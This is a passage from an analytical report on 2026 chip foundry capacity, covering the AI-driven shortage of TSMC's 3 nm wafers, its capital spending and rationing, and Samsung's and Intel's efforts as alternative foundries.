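Chiam and colleagues estimate that accelerators, their CPUs and networking chips take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027, even though TSMC is adding capacity. Phones and PCs get most of the rest. These figures come from SemiAnalysis's own models, and outsiders can't check them because TSMC publishes neither its N3 wafer count nor AI's share of it. They are consistent with TSMC's accounts, in which high-performance computing, the category that includes AI, rose from 55% to 68% of revenue between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones fell from 32% to 21%.

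Phone chips are the obvious source of more wafers, because the memory shortage is likely to reduce phone sales. Chiam and colleagues estimate phone chip demand at 437,000 N3 wafers for the year. Moving 5% of those to accelerators would yield about 100,000 more Rubins or 300,000 more TPU v7s. Moving 25% would yield about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPU v7s.

The larger shift implies only about six Rubins per wafer. Each Rubin has two large dies, so that is about 12 good dies from a wafer that fits about 60. The estimate probably includes the wafer area for each Rubin's share of CPUs and switches, or assumes a low yield. Making 700,000 more Rubins would also require 5.6 million more HBM4 stacks and more packaging.

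### Why 60% of N3 is compatible with 12% of advanced logic

Epoch AI's estimate that accelerators used about 12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025 is far below the 60% estimate for 2026, mostly because the two are shares of different totals. The 12% is a share of all 3, 4 and 5 nm wafers and comes to about 400,000 wafers, while the 60% is a share of N3 wafers alone. If 437,000 phone wafers are at most 41% of N3's 2026 output, that output is at least 1.07 million wafers. If the 400,000 wafers from 2025 had all been N3, they would be up to 38% of that output, about three times the 12% share.

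The rest of the gap comes from growth and from SemiAnalysis's wider definition, which also includes CPUs and networking chips. Epoch AI counted only accelerators from four designers.

The 12% may also be somewhat low. TSMC said AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, according to LSEG's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). That is about $22 billion of $122 billion. If a third of it paid for packaging, the rest would still be about a fifth of what the 3 and 5 nm generations earned. The two figures needn't conflict, because TSMC's category covers more customers than Epoch AI's four and its late-2025 revenue includes wafers for accelerators that went on sale in 2026. But TSMC's figure suggests that AI was already a large user of advanced wafers before the move to N3.

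### How TSMC decides how much to build

TSMC estimates demand from the bottom up, by adding up the products its customers plan, and from the top down, by estimating how many chips the whole market could absorb. For a leading process, talks with customers now start at least two to three years before production, so TSMC knows a good deal about what each designer intends to launch and when. It also consults the cloud companies that buy the finished accelerators, and some of them now approach TSMC directly to request capacity.

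The bottom-up total tends to be too high even if every customer is honest. Wei said in July 2026 that chief executives have to be aggressive, so "all the truth together is not a truth". Suppose cloud companies will buy ten million accelerators in 2028. Nvidia might plan for 70% of them, Google for 25%, AMD and Amazon for 15% each and smaller designers for 5%. No single plan is absurd, but together they add up to 13 million. A foundry that built for all 13 million would leave almost a quarter of its new capacity idle.

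A shortage makes the forecasts less accurate. A customer that expects to receive only 80% of an order has a reason to order 25% more than it needs, and it cancels the excess as soon as supply improves. The foundry therefore decides what to build while orders are inflated, and the cancellations come after the factory is built.

TSMC went through this between 2020 and 2023. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in the spring of 2020. When car sales recovered a few months later, makers of PCs, phones and games consoles had taken their capacity. Buyers in many industries began ordering early and stockpiling chips. In April 2021 TSMC said it would invest $100 billion over three years, and its capital spending rose from $17 billion in 2020 to $30 billion in 2021 and $36 billion in 2022.

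By the second half of 2022, demand for PCs and phones had dropped, and chip designers were using up their inventories. TSMC cut its 2022 budget, originally $40 billion to $44 billion, and postponed a 7 nm fab in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Its 7 nm lines ran well below capacity, and their share of wafer revenue fell from 27% in 2022 to 19% in 2023. In 2023, TSMC's total revenue fell by about 9% in dollar terms, and its gross margin fell from 59.6% to 54.4%. The fabs of UMC, a smaller Taiwanese foundry that makes older generations of chips, were full in 2022 but only about two-thirds full at the end of 2023.

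ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, in the middle of this slump. TSMC had idle production lines when it made the decisions that set its 2026 capacity.

By October 2026 TSMC had also sent its own teams to the United States to gauge demand by looking at data centre construction and power supply, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*, and Wei called the results positive. These checks can help TSMC judge whether a data centre will be ready for its chips, but they are much weaker evidence of whether its owner will still want more chips in 2029.

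### Where more N3 wafers can come from

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches a preset target, but in April 2026 Wei said the company was making an exception for N3, according to LSEG's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC normally stops because customers then move on to the next generation, and new tools for the old one would have few years to earn back their cost. In Taiwan, it also reserves land near its research centre for its newest process.

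The dates below include the changes TSMC announced in October, which 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reproduces from the call.

| Source of extra N3 wafers | When |
|---|---|
| Higher productivity in existing fabs | Under way, and the main source in 2026 and 2027 |
| Sharing work among N7, N5 and N3 lines | Under way |
| Converting 5 nm tools in Tainan, Taiwan | Under way, in stages |
| New fab in Tainan | Volume production in the first half of 2027 |
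| Second fab in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Another new fab in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| Second fab in Japan | 2028 |

Productivity means getting more wafers from the same machines, through shorter maintenance stops, faster recipes or fewer test wafers. Sharing works because a 3 nm wafer has many coarse layers, such as the upper wiring, that older equipment can print. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC is moving some layers to other fabs, and they expect effective N3 utilisation to pass 100% in the second half of 2026. A fab can exceed its rated capacity because that figure is based on normal downtime and on the fab doing every step itself.

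Converting a 5 nm line to 3 nm is quicker than building a new fab because the clean room already exists and many 5 nm machines, including the EUV scanners, can make 3 nm chips. TSMC still has to add some equipment, rearrange the line and qualify it again, and each converted line stops making 5 nm wafers. Blackwell and many other chips are made on those wafers, so TSMC can convert lines only as fast as customers leave the older process.

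Multiplying each generation's share of wafer revenue by TSMC's total revenue gives a rough estimate of its sales. By this estimate, N3 sales rose about 70%, from about $9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $15.4 billion in the third, while 5 nm sales stayed at about $13 billion. TSMC opened no new N3 fab in those months, so some of the increase must have come from conversion and productivity. Higher prices and wafers already in the line at the start of the year probably contributed too, but the published figures don't separate these effects.

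The new fabs will add far more capacity, but slowly. A fab's output keeps rising after volume production begins, so one that starts in the first half of 2027 will probably not be full until 2028 or later. N3 is a mature process, though, so its yield should rise faster than that of a new process. The first Tainan fab will contribute few accelerators before late 2027. These dates fit the view of Chiam and colleagues, who judged in March 2026 that TSMC could not fully meet demand for about two years.

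N2 may bring some relief, since phone designers who move to it free N3 wafers for other customers. Chiam and colleagues think the N3 shortage is hastening this move. In July Robert Sanders, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, said his colleagues in the field assumed that demand for 3 nm and newer processes was 30% to 50% above supply. Wei declined to give a number for the gap.

### What the money buys, and when

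| Year | Capex, billion dollars | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30.0 | 53% |
| 2022 | 36.3 | 48% |
| 2023 | 30.4 | 44% |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 33% |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 33% |
| 2026 (budget) | 60 to 64 | 34% to 36% |

TSMC's 2026 budget was $52 billion to $56 billion in January. Huang, the chief financial officer, said in April that he expected the high end of that range, and in July he raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC left it unchanged in October. Wei attributed the July increase to rising demand and higher tool prices, so some of the extra $8 billion buys no extra wafers. The tools needed to make a given number of N2 wafers a month also cost substantially more than those for the same number of N3 wafers, and tools for A14 will cost more again.

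TSMC may struggle to spend the whole budget by December. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* puts spending in the first nine months at $40.64 billion. TSMC would have to spend more than $19 billion in the last quarter to reach even $60 billion, and the most it has spent in a quarter so far is $15.7 billion. Toolmakers' deliveries may bunch at the end of the year, or some payments may slip into 2027.

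TSMC's 2026 budget does little to ease the 2026 shortage. In January Wei said it would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and a little in 2027, and that TSMC was aiming at supply in 2028 and 2029. *TSMC Risk*, a Stratechery essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, quotes these remarks. The small increase in 2027 comes from existing buildings, such as the second Arizona fab, where TSMC is installing tools this year. The rest of the money goes first into constructing buildings and clean rooms.

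About 70% to 80% of the budget, or $42 billion to $51 billion, goes to advanced processes. At $20 billion a fab, that pays for two to two and a half fabs, and fewer at N2 prices. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction, including packaging plants, so its spending can't fall soon. Huang said spending from 2026 to 2028 would be significantly higher than the $101 billion of the previous three years. TSMC has given no figure for 2027. According to 张, analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect $75 billion on average, while Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

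### The N2 ramp as a measured example

TSMC began volume production of N2 in the last quarter of 2025, at two sites in Taiwan. It first reported N2 revenue separately in the second quarter of 2026, when N2 made up 3% of wafer revenue, or roughly $1.2 billion. In the third quarter, N2's share rose to 8%, or roughly $3.7 billion. N3's first two reported quarters, in late 2023, were about $1 billion and $2.9 billion. N2 started selling a quarter sooner after the start of volume production than N3 did, and its revenue is growing at least as fast in dollars. N2 wafers cost more, though, so the number of wafers may be similar.

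Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the third-quarter fall in gross margin, from 67.7% to 66.4%, to N2 shipments. Huang had expected N2 alone to lower the margin by three to four points, but full fabs and lower costs elsewhere offset most of that.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what TSMC earns on N2. Suppose that without N2 the gross margin would have been 3.5 points higher, at 69.9%. N2 made up 8% of sales, so its own margin $m$ must satisfy

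$$0.92 \times 69.9 + 0.08 \times m = 66.4$$

which gives about 26%. With a cost of three points the answer is about 32%, and with four points about 20%. TSMC still makes a gross profit on N2, but well under half of what it makes on a dollar of other sales.

Huang expected N3's gross margin to reach the company average only in the second half of 2026, more than three and a half years after production began. By then N3 was in short supply and every line was full.

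TSMC expects annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. Its inventory fell by five days to 82 days in the third quarter as it shipped more wafers, after two quarters of filling the N2 line. But phones are moving to N2, and accelerators will need it next, starting with AMD's MI400. N2 will ease the N3 shortage only to the extent that phone designers leave N3 faster than AI designers move to N2.

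### Did TSMC invest too little?

Thompson attributes the 2026 shortage to TSMC's cuts in capital spending in 2023 and 2024, since a new fab takes years to build. TSMC made those cuts in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, while cloud companies were sharply increasing their own spending. He calls TSMC a brake on the AI build-out. Chiam and colleagues agree about the cause, writing that demand for N3 caught TSMC "flat-footed" and that its capital spending did not pass its 2022 peak until 2025.

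The revenue shares in the table above support the charge. TSMC spent about half its revenue on capex in 2021 and 2022, but only about a third from 2024 on, even with the record budget of 2026. Its forecasts were also too low. In January 2025 it expected revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a mid-40s percentage a year until 2029, and a year later it raised that to a mid-to-high-50s percentage. Compounded over five years, the higher rate means about 50% more revenue in 2029. In July 2026 Wei said the true figure was even higher but declined to give it.

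TSMC had good reasons for caution in 2023. Its sales were falling, its 7 nm lines were partly idle, and the accelerator shortage came mainly from a lack of packaging capacity. AI chips used only a small share of its advanced wafers, so a new N3 fab would have looked like a bet on growth in demand that no customer had yet shown. Its caution in 2024 is harder to defend. If talks with customers start two to three years ahead, TSMC must have known by then that Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all planning N3 chips for 2026, though it probably did not know how many they would sell. Its capital spending was still slightly lower in 2024 than in 2023.

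Wei said in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be a disaster for TSMC. Thompson accepts that this caution is rational, since idle fabs turn high margins into losses. But he argues that when TSMC builds too little, it shifts the risk to the cloud companies, which lose revenue they could have earned, and that this loss never appears in TSMC's accounts.

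A standard model from operations research, the newsvendor model, makes this precise. A firm that must choose its capacity $K$ before it knows demand $D$ earns the most if it builds until

$$P(D \le K) = \frac{u}{u + o}$$

where $u$ is the profit it loses on each wafer it cannot supply and $o$ is the cost of each wafer slot it leaves idle. The left side is the chance that capacity turns out to be enough. Suppose that a wafer sells for $20,000, that tools cost $8,300 per wafer and that everything else costs $4,000. An idle slot then costs $8,300 and a lost sale costs $7,700 in profit, so the firm should build enough to meet demand in 48% of the cases it can imagine. Now suppose that customers have nowhere else to go, so they wait, and each shortfall costs the firm only a fifth of the profit, or $1,540. It should then build enough for only 16% of cases.

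This model puts numbers on Thompson's argument that only a credible rival would make TSMC build more, because only then would TSMC lose customers in a shortage. The cost estimates are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on the numbers. The model also covers a single period, while TSMC can spread the cost of a fab over many years of demand.

TSMC's behaviour since then is consistent with Thompson's account but doesn't prove it. The July increase came while several US companies were talking to Samsung and Intel, and Wei said that TSMC always considers the competition when it plans capacity. 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) reported that he said in October that TSMC did not want to "leave food on the table for others". But demand had also risen, which would justify more capex with or without competitors. TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth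 from close to 30% in January to 44% in October.

### Why TSMC rations without raising prices very far

In a shortage, prices usually rise until enough buyers drop out, as has happened with memory. TSMC has raised its prices too, but by far less than its customers could bear. Huang calls its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic". Asked in July about charging more, Wei said that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase and that he did not want to squeeze them out of the market.

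In the earlier example, a working phone die cost $35 and a working AI die about $700. At five times the wafer price, they would cost $175 and about $3,500. Nvidia could pay that because it sells accelerators for tens of thousands of dollars, but a phone maker could not, so phone chips would leave N3 almost entirely.

TSMC has reasons to keep its phone customers even though AI customers would pay more. Phone makers place the first large orders on each new process, and without those orders N2 and A14 would start with fewer wafers and their yields would rise more slowly. Phone orders would also fill some of the fabs if AI demand collapsed. A designer that has moved its chips to Samsung or Intel is unlikely to return as soon as prices fall, so TSMC might lose that customer for ten years in exchange for two or three years of extra margin.

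Memory makers face less of this risk because ordinary DRAM is a commodity, so a buyer who switches supplier over price can switch back the next year. High prices would also add little supply in the short run, since no new N3 fab can be finished before 2027 at any price.

The shortage means TSMC has to decide which customers get wafers. Wei insists that it does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites". Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" and say that in 2026 it clearly favours AI customers over consumer electronics, because AI chips have larger dies and more complex packaging, and AI customers' growth drives TSMC's own. In July Wei himself said that TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers among CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators, which is hard to do without choosing between customers. The fall in the phone share of revenue doesn't show whether TSMC favoured AI customers,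 because expensive memory was reducing phone sales anyway.

Rationing by relationship also gives customers a reason to share their plans early and keep their promises, since TSMC can remember who inflated an order. This helps TSMC forecast demand but puts newcomers, who have no history with the company, at a disadvantage.

TSMC may be growing less restrained. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that supply chain sources heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more openly on its October call. Average revenue per wafer also seems to be rising. According to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026), TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers in the third quarter, about 10% more than in the second, while revenue rose 16%. Most of the increase in revenue per wafer probably comes from the shift towards N2 and N3, which make up a small share of wafers but 41%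 of wafer revenue.

### Are tools a bottleneck?

In July Huang said TSMC worked with toolmakers well in advance and did "not foresee any bottlenecks" to its expansion. In October he again said TSMC worked with them in advance, but acknowledged that the supply of tools was tight. Late tool deliveries have affected TSMC before. It attributed about half of the cut to its 2022 budget to them.

The tool most likely to run short is the EUV scanner, since ASML is the only supplier. In November 2022 ASML planned to have capacity for 90 standard EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, and for 20 a year of a newer type, High-NA, by 2027 or 2028. It sold 53 EUV machines in 2023, 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025. Sales were far below the planned capacity, so customers' orders seem to have limited them. ASML's output does not explain why TSMC lacked N3 capacity in 2026.

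EUV machines could become a constraint in the next few years. Suppose that an N3 wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and that one machine can do 50,000 a month. A fab with 30,000 wafer starts a month then needs 12 machines. Sales at the 2025 level would equip four such fabs a year, and 90 machines would equip seven or eight. Samsung, Intel and the memory makers need EUV too, and newer processes need more of it. High-NA EUV machines will not help TSMC soon, because it plans to adopt them only in 2030.

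For now, TSMC is limited more by clean-room space than by scanners. Chiam and colleagues say that it can't simply add N3 wafer starts because it has no finished space for the machines. Converted 5 nm lines need few new scanners because they already have their own. As the new fabs open in 2027 and 2028, TSMC will have the space and will need more scanners.

ASML seems to expect this. On TSMC's July call, Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan said that ASML had announced the day before that it would expand its EUV capacity for 2028. He asked whether competitors might buy the extra machines and build enough capacity to threaten TSMC. Wei replied that government support and money were welcome but that technology, manufacturing and customer trust mattered more. He did not say how many of the machines TSMC had reserved.

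## Samsung's foundry: an early 3-nanometre process with few large customers

Samsung was the obvious alternative for designers who could not get enough of TSMC's N3 wafers in 2026. It announced 3 nm production on 30 June 2022, about half a year before TSMC, but few large designers ever used that process, and its foundry stayed small. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had 72.5% of the world foundry market and Samsung had 5.9%, according to TrendForce figures cited in *퀄컴 놓쳤는데 테일러는 찼다…삼성 2나노, AI칩이 채운다* (조, 2026).

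### A new transistor and a small first customer

A transistor is a switch in which a gate controls the current through a strip of silicon called the channel. For about a decade, leading processes had shaped the channel as an upright fin with the gate on three sides. As fins shrink, more current leaks through when the switch is off. Samsung's 3 nm process replaced the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets and wrapped the gate around each sheet, a design called gate-all-around. To build it, the fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, cuts them into strips, etches away the silicon-germanium without damaging the silicon, and fills the narrow gaps with insulator and metal. Several of these steps were new to volume production, so engineers had to find new kinds of defects.

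Samsung's 3-nanometre process was the first commercial process to use gate-all-around transistors (Smith, 2022, *Samsung Starts 3nm Production*). TSMC kept fin-based transistors for N3 and switched to gate-all-around only with N2, more than three years after Samsung.

Samsung (2022) claimed that its first 3 nm process used 45% less power, performed 23% better and took up 16% less area than its own 5 nm process. A 16% smaller area means about 1.2 times as many transistors per square millimetre. TSMC claimed that N3E was about 1.3 times as dense as its own 5 nm process, which by most estimates was already denser than Samsung's. So even with a perfect yield, Samsung's first 3 nm wafers would have held fewer transistors than TSMC's.

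Samsung did not name its first customer. The trade press identified it as PanSemi, a Chinese designer of chips for mining cryptocurrency, and in 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights found a Samsung 3 nm chip inside a bitcoin-mining machine. Mining chips suit an immature process because they are tiny and consist of many copies of one circuit, so a defect does little damage. But miners order far fewer wafers than phone makers, and their chips give engineers few unusual layouts to learn from.

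### The yields that outsiders reported

Samsung does not publish yields, so every yield figure below comes from the press or from analysts. In early 2023 it told investors that the first 3 nm generation had reached a stable yield, but it did not give a number.

| Reported | Process | Yield | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 4 nm, a Qualcomm phone chip | About 35% | South Korean trade press |
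| Late 2022 | 3 nm, first generation | About 20% | South Korean press |
| July 2023 | 3 nm, first generation | About 60% | A South Korean brokerage |
| Late 2024 | 3 nm, second generation | About 20% | South Korean press |
| Early 2025 | 2 nm, trial production | About 30% | South Korean press |
| August 2026 | 2 nm | Near 55% | Tom's Hardware |
| September 2026 | 2 nm, first generation | Near 60% | DIGITIMES, cited by 조 |

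Samsung's 3 nm process may have improved between 2023 and late 2024, even though its reported yield fell from 60% to 20%, because the two figures may refer to chips of different sizes. Reports rarely identify the chip. If the 60% was for a 25 mm² mining chip, the Poisson formula implies about two fatal defects per square centimetre. At that density, only 13% of 100 mm² phone dies would work. The 20% was reportedly for a phone processor.

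If the 60% yield at 2 nm is for a phone processor of about 100 mm², it implies roughly 0.5 defects per square centimetre. At that density, the earlier examples gave one to eight working 814 mm² AI dies per wafer. 조 takes the 60% as a sign that Samsung is becoming ready for large AI chips, which seems too optimistic for the largest ones.

### How low yield and few customers feed each other

People in the industry often describe Samsung's foundry as caught in a loop. A low yield raises the cost of each working die and makes deliveries hard to predict, a serious problem for a phone maker with a fixed launch date. Large customers therefore go elsewhere, which leaves the fab with fewer wafers to learn from and to spread the cost of its tools over. By the time the yield is good, TSMC is selling the next generation, and designers choosing a foundry for it remember Samsung's problems with the previous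 one.

Samsung can break the loop by cutting prices, but only for small chips. Suppose Samsung has 0.5 defects per square centimetre, while TSMC has 0.1 and charges $20,000 a wafer. Samsung would have to charge about $13,400 a wafer to match TSMC's cost per phone die, which is a steep discount but a possible one. For the 814 mm² processor, it would have to charge about $700 a wafer, which is too low for any foundry.

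TSMC's N3 supports this account. Its first version also had yield problems, but Apple bought large volumes from the start, reportedly paying only for working dies. TSMC made less profit on those wafers but gained production experience. Samsung had no such buyer for 3 nm. Its phone division would have been the natural one. The division had planned to use the Exynos 2500, a processor made on the second 3 nm generation, in its Galaxy S25 phones, but every S25 carried a Qualcomm chip made by TSMC. The Exynos 2500 appeared months later in a folding phone that sells in much smaller numbers.

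### Did customers leave because the process was bad?

A rival explanation is that Samsung lost customers mostly because its processes were worse than TSMC's. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* takes roughly this view, arguing that Samsung lags TSMC because of yield and not because it lacks fabs or customers.

The dates support the rival explanation. Qualcomm used Samsung's 5 nm and 4 nm processes for its flagship phone chips of 2021 and early 2022. In May 2022, a month before Samsung's 3 nm announcement, Qualcomm announced the Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1, a TSMC-made revision of its flagship, and its flagships have stayed at TSMC since. Problems with 3 nm therefore cannot have caused the move. Samsung also had plenty of volume, since Qualcomm, Google and Samsung's own phone division all used its 5 nm and 4 nm lines. If the reported 35% yield is right, yield was already low on a process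 that still used fins and had large customers.

The Qualcomm chip comes closest to a controlled comparison, because its design was nearly the same on Samsung's and TSMC's processes. Qualcomm claimed about 10% higher clock speeds and up to 30% lower power for the TSMC version. Small design changes may explain some of that, but such a large power difference suggests that Samsung's transistors were weaker, which producing more chips would not necessarily fix.

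Google's move is harder to interpret. Samsung made the first four generations of Google's Tensor phone chip, but Google moved the fifth, launched in August 2025, to TSMC's 3 nm process. Analysts thought Samsung's 4 nm yield had improved considerably by 2023, so Google was not simply leaving a failing process. It needed a 3 nm process for its next chip, and when it was deciding, Apple was using TSMC's but no large phone chip had used Samsung's. Google's choice fits the loop, but Google could also have tested both processes and preferred TSMC's.

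Samsung's trouble probably began with the process, while it still had customers, and losing those customers then slowed the repair. Changing the transistor and the node at once made the repair harder, because Samsung had to debug a new structure with mining chips as its main outside product. This account also fits Hatch and Mowery's finding that yield rises through deliberate engineering and that volume alone does little.

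Samsung's foundry improved its 4 nm process after its largest customer left, which counts against a strict version of the loop. On its October 2026 earnings call, Samsung said the 4 nm base die for its HBM4 memory had reached the highest yield its foundry had ever achieved so early in production, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*. Samsung gave no number, and a base die is less demanding than a flagship phone processor. Part of the volume also came from inside the company, since Samsung's memory business buys the base dies.

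Samsung could also afford to wait. The foundry and the memory business are in the same division, which made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, even though analysts think the foundry was still losing money. Samsung does not report the foundry's profit separately, but analysts estimate that the foundry and Samsung's chip design unit will together lose 6 to 8 trillion won in 2026 and 4 to 5 trillion in 2027, according to 이 in *삼성 파운드리, 스마트폰에서 AI로 중심 이동…내년 HPC 매출 50% 돌파*. An independent foundry with losses like these would probably have had to abandon the leading edge.

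### Taylor, a fab that waited for customers

In November 2021 Samsung announced a $17 billion fab in Taylor, Texas, and said it would start production in the second half of 2024. It missed that date by more than two years. Tom's Hardware writes that construction stalled through 2024 and into 2025, and that reports at the time attributed this to a lack of committed customers and yield problems on the process Samsung meant to install. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that Samsung was delaying the fab's completion because it had no customers, and that the process it had originally planned no longer matched what buyers wanted.

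Samsung itself said much less. When the US government cut its subsidy for the Texas project in December 2024, from up to $6.4 billion to up to $4.745 billion, Samsung said it had revised its investment plans to make them more efficient. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, Samsung (2025) listed starting operations at Taylor "in a timely manner" among its goals for 2026. The claim that the plant lacked customers therefore rests on unnamed sources, but it is plausible because work at the site picked up after the first big order.

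Samsung disclosed that order on 28 July 2025. The contract is worth 22.8 trillion won, about $16.5 billion, and runs until the end of 2033. The filing did not name the buyer, but Elon Musk identified it as Tesla the same day. He wrote that Samsung's Texas fab would make Tesla's AI6 chip, that the sum was a minimum and that actual output would probably be several times higher. He also said Tesla would help Samsung make its production more efficient. Samsung has confirmed only the sum and the dates.

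Although the contract is large for Samsung, it would fill only about a fifth of Taylor's target output. At $20,000 a wafer, $16.5 billion buys 825,000 wafers, or about 10,600 a month from the middle of 2027 to the end of 2033. Tom's Hardware gives Taylor's target as 50,000 wafer starts a month. If the tools cost $15 billion and Samsung writes them off over five years, as in the earlier example, the write-offs alone would come to about $23,600 a wafer at 10,600 wafers a month, more than the wafer sells for. At 50,000 a month, they would be $5,000 a wafer. Samsung will install tools in stages, which reduces the problem, but Taylor needs either the larger Tesla orders that Musk described or several other customers.

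Tesla has also depended on Samsung's schedule. Samsung's version of AI5, the Tesla chip before AI6, reached tape-out in July 2026, according to a Samsung engineer's since-deleted post, reported in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026). TSMC also makes AI5, and its version had taped out months earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that AI6 has slipped by about six months because of a delayed engineering run on Samsung's 2 nm line, pushing volume production towards late 2027.

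Samsung moved the first equipment into Taylor in April 2026 and said on its October call that the clean room was running and tools were arriving. Wang (2026) expected trial runs in the second half of December in *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December*. *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (EconoTimes, 4 December) gave the same start date, with full-scale production in early 2027. A new fab usually needs at least a year or two to ramp, so Taylor is unlikely to reach target output before 2028.

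### What TSMC's shortage has brought Samsung

By late 2026 customers were coming to Samsung even though its reported yields were still mediocre, because designers who cannot get TSMC wafers may otherwise have no chips at all. Samsung expects to win more than twice as many 2 nm projects in 2026 as in 2025, and expects demand to exceed capacity on all its processes at 8 nm and below in 2027, according to 이, in *삼성 파운드리 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘는다"…2나노 수주 2배*. But each project is a chip design, so the growth in projects is a poor guide to how many wafers they will need.

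The customers' names come mostly from the press.

| Work for Samsung's foundry | Basis | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nm AI processor for a large customer | Samsung, no name given | Late 2026 |
| Tesla AI5 and AI6, 2 nm | Samsung filing for AI6; Musk named Tesla | 2027 |
| New product for a large 2 nm customer | Samsung, no name given | Second half of 2027 |
| Amazon and Google server processors, 2 nm | Industry sources | 2028 at the earliest |
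| HBM base dies for AMD and Nvidia, 2 nm | Press report; Samsung declined to comment | 2030 |
| Input/output die for a Google TPU, 2 nm | Press reports of talks | Not known |

The last four rows vary in quality. 조 reports that customers have in effect booked all of the first Taylor fab, with Tesla, Broadcom and chips connected with Arm as the main names. The report on base dies concerns a second Taylor fab, which Samsung has said will begin production in 2030. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, relayed it from Reuters in November 2026. iXBT's *Samsung может получить контракты на производство 2-нанометровых процессоров Amazon Graviton 6* (2026) says that TSMC would probably make the first batches of the Amazon and Google processors in any case.

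Several of these orders are for parts in which a poor yield does limited damage. An input/output die, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the system, is usually much smaller than the main processor die. Google would presumably leave the main die at TSMC. *TSMC만으론 부족했나…구글, 삼성전자 2나노 검토說* (박, 2026) describes Google's talks with Samsung as a way for the company to spread its supply beyond TSMC. Tesla's chips are the exception and will depend much more on Samsung's yield than a small supporting die would. Musk has said that AI5 fits in half a lithography field, or about 430 mm². At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, about 15 of the 132 such dies on a wafer would work, compared with 86 at 0.1.

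Qualcomm has not returned to Samsung for its best chips. Both of its new flagship phone processors of 2026 use TSMC's 2 nm process, 조 reports. Samsung's own phones have partly replaced that demand. Some Galaxy S26 models use the Exynos 2600, made on Samsung's first 2 nm generation, and a successor on the second generation was due to enter mass production in the last quarter of 2026. Samsung can therefore learn from making a phone chip at 2 nm, which it could not do in the first two years of 3 nm production.

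A shortage of engineers may limit how fast Samsung can use its opportunity. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung weighs outsourcing Google TPU back-end design as 2nm demand grows* that Samsung was considering outsourcing some of the layout work on Google's die because 2 nm orders were stretching its own staff. Samsung's Taylor factory will need experienced people at the same time, and the company is already sending specialists there from Korea.

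A Samsung official said the AI chips the company had won orders for would start to enter production only at the end of 2026 and bring in substantial revenue from 2027. If Samsung's Taylor plant ever reaches 50,000 wafer starts a month, it will make 600,000 wafers a year. An industry estimate quoted by iXBT puts unmet demand for TSMC's N3 wafers in 2026 at the same number. But Taylor's wafers would be 2 nm, would arrive years later, and at today's reported yields would hold far fewer working chips.

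Some of the demand for a second foundry may fade before Samsung's new orders reach volume. In early December 2026 Nafea Bshara, who leads chip design at Amazon's cloud business, told Taiwanese reporters that he had no interest in a second foundry for its own sake and would be happy with one supplier that could provide all the capacity Amazon needed, according to udn's *擬出席台積電美廠擴建典禮 AWS副總裁：沒有魏哲家活不下去*. He was about to visit TSMC's Arizona site and had reason to be polite, but his preference depended on TSMC having enough capacity, which it did not have in 2026. TSMC's new N3 fabs open in 2027 and 2028, just as most of Samsung's new orders are supposed to reach volume.

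## Intel's foundry: its own chips as the first customer

Intel designs processors for PCs and servers and makes most of them itself, so its fabs begin each new process with a large customer. Samsung's foundry, by contrast, could not count on even its own phone division as a customer for its 3 nm process. In the second quarter of 2026, Intel's manufacturing arm, Intel Foundry, had revenue of $5.77 billion, but only $293 million came from other companies, according to Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator. Much of that came from Altera, a maker of programmable chips that Intel owned until it sold 51% of the company in September 2025. Intel sold Altera $181 million of goods and services in the quarter. If all of that was foundry work, other outside customers paid Intel Foundry about $112 million, or 2% of its revenue.

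### What an in-house customer gives a fab

A new process needs a customer to buy its wafers while the yield is still poor. Intel's own product groups buy them, and their profits cover the cost. The foundry lost $2.1 billion in the same quarter that the product groups earned $4.8 billion. Intel attributes part of the foundry's loss to 18A, its newest process, whose wafers still cost more than wafers from its older processes.

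Intel's own chips are less useful for learning how to serve other firms. They are mostly variations on one kind of product, a fast general-purpose processor, and for decades Intel's designers worked beside the engineers who developed the process and could ask them when a design rule was unclear. Outside designers depend instead on the process design kit, standard design software and licensed circuit blocks already tested on the process. Intel had little reason to build up any of these while its only large customer was itself.

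Outside designers also have to worry about Intel's conflict of interest. Many sell processors that compete with Intel's, and in a shortage Intel would decide whether the wafers went to its own chips or theirs.

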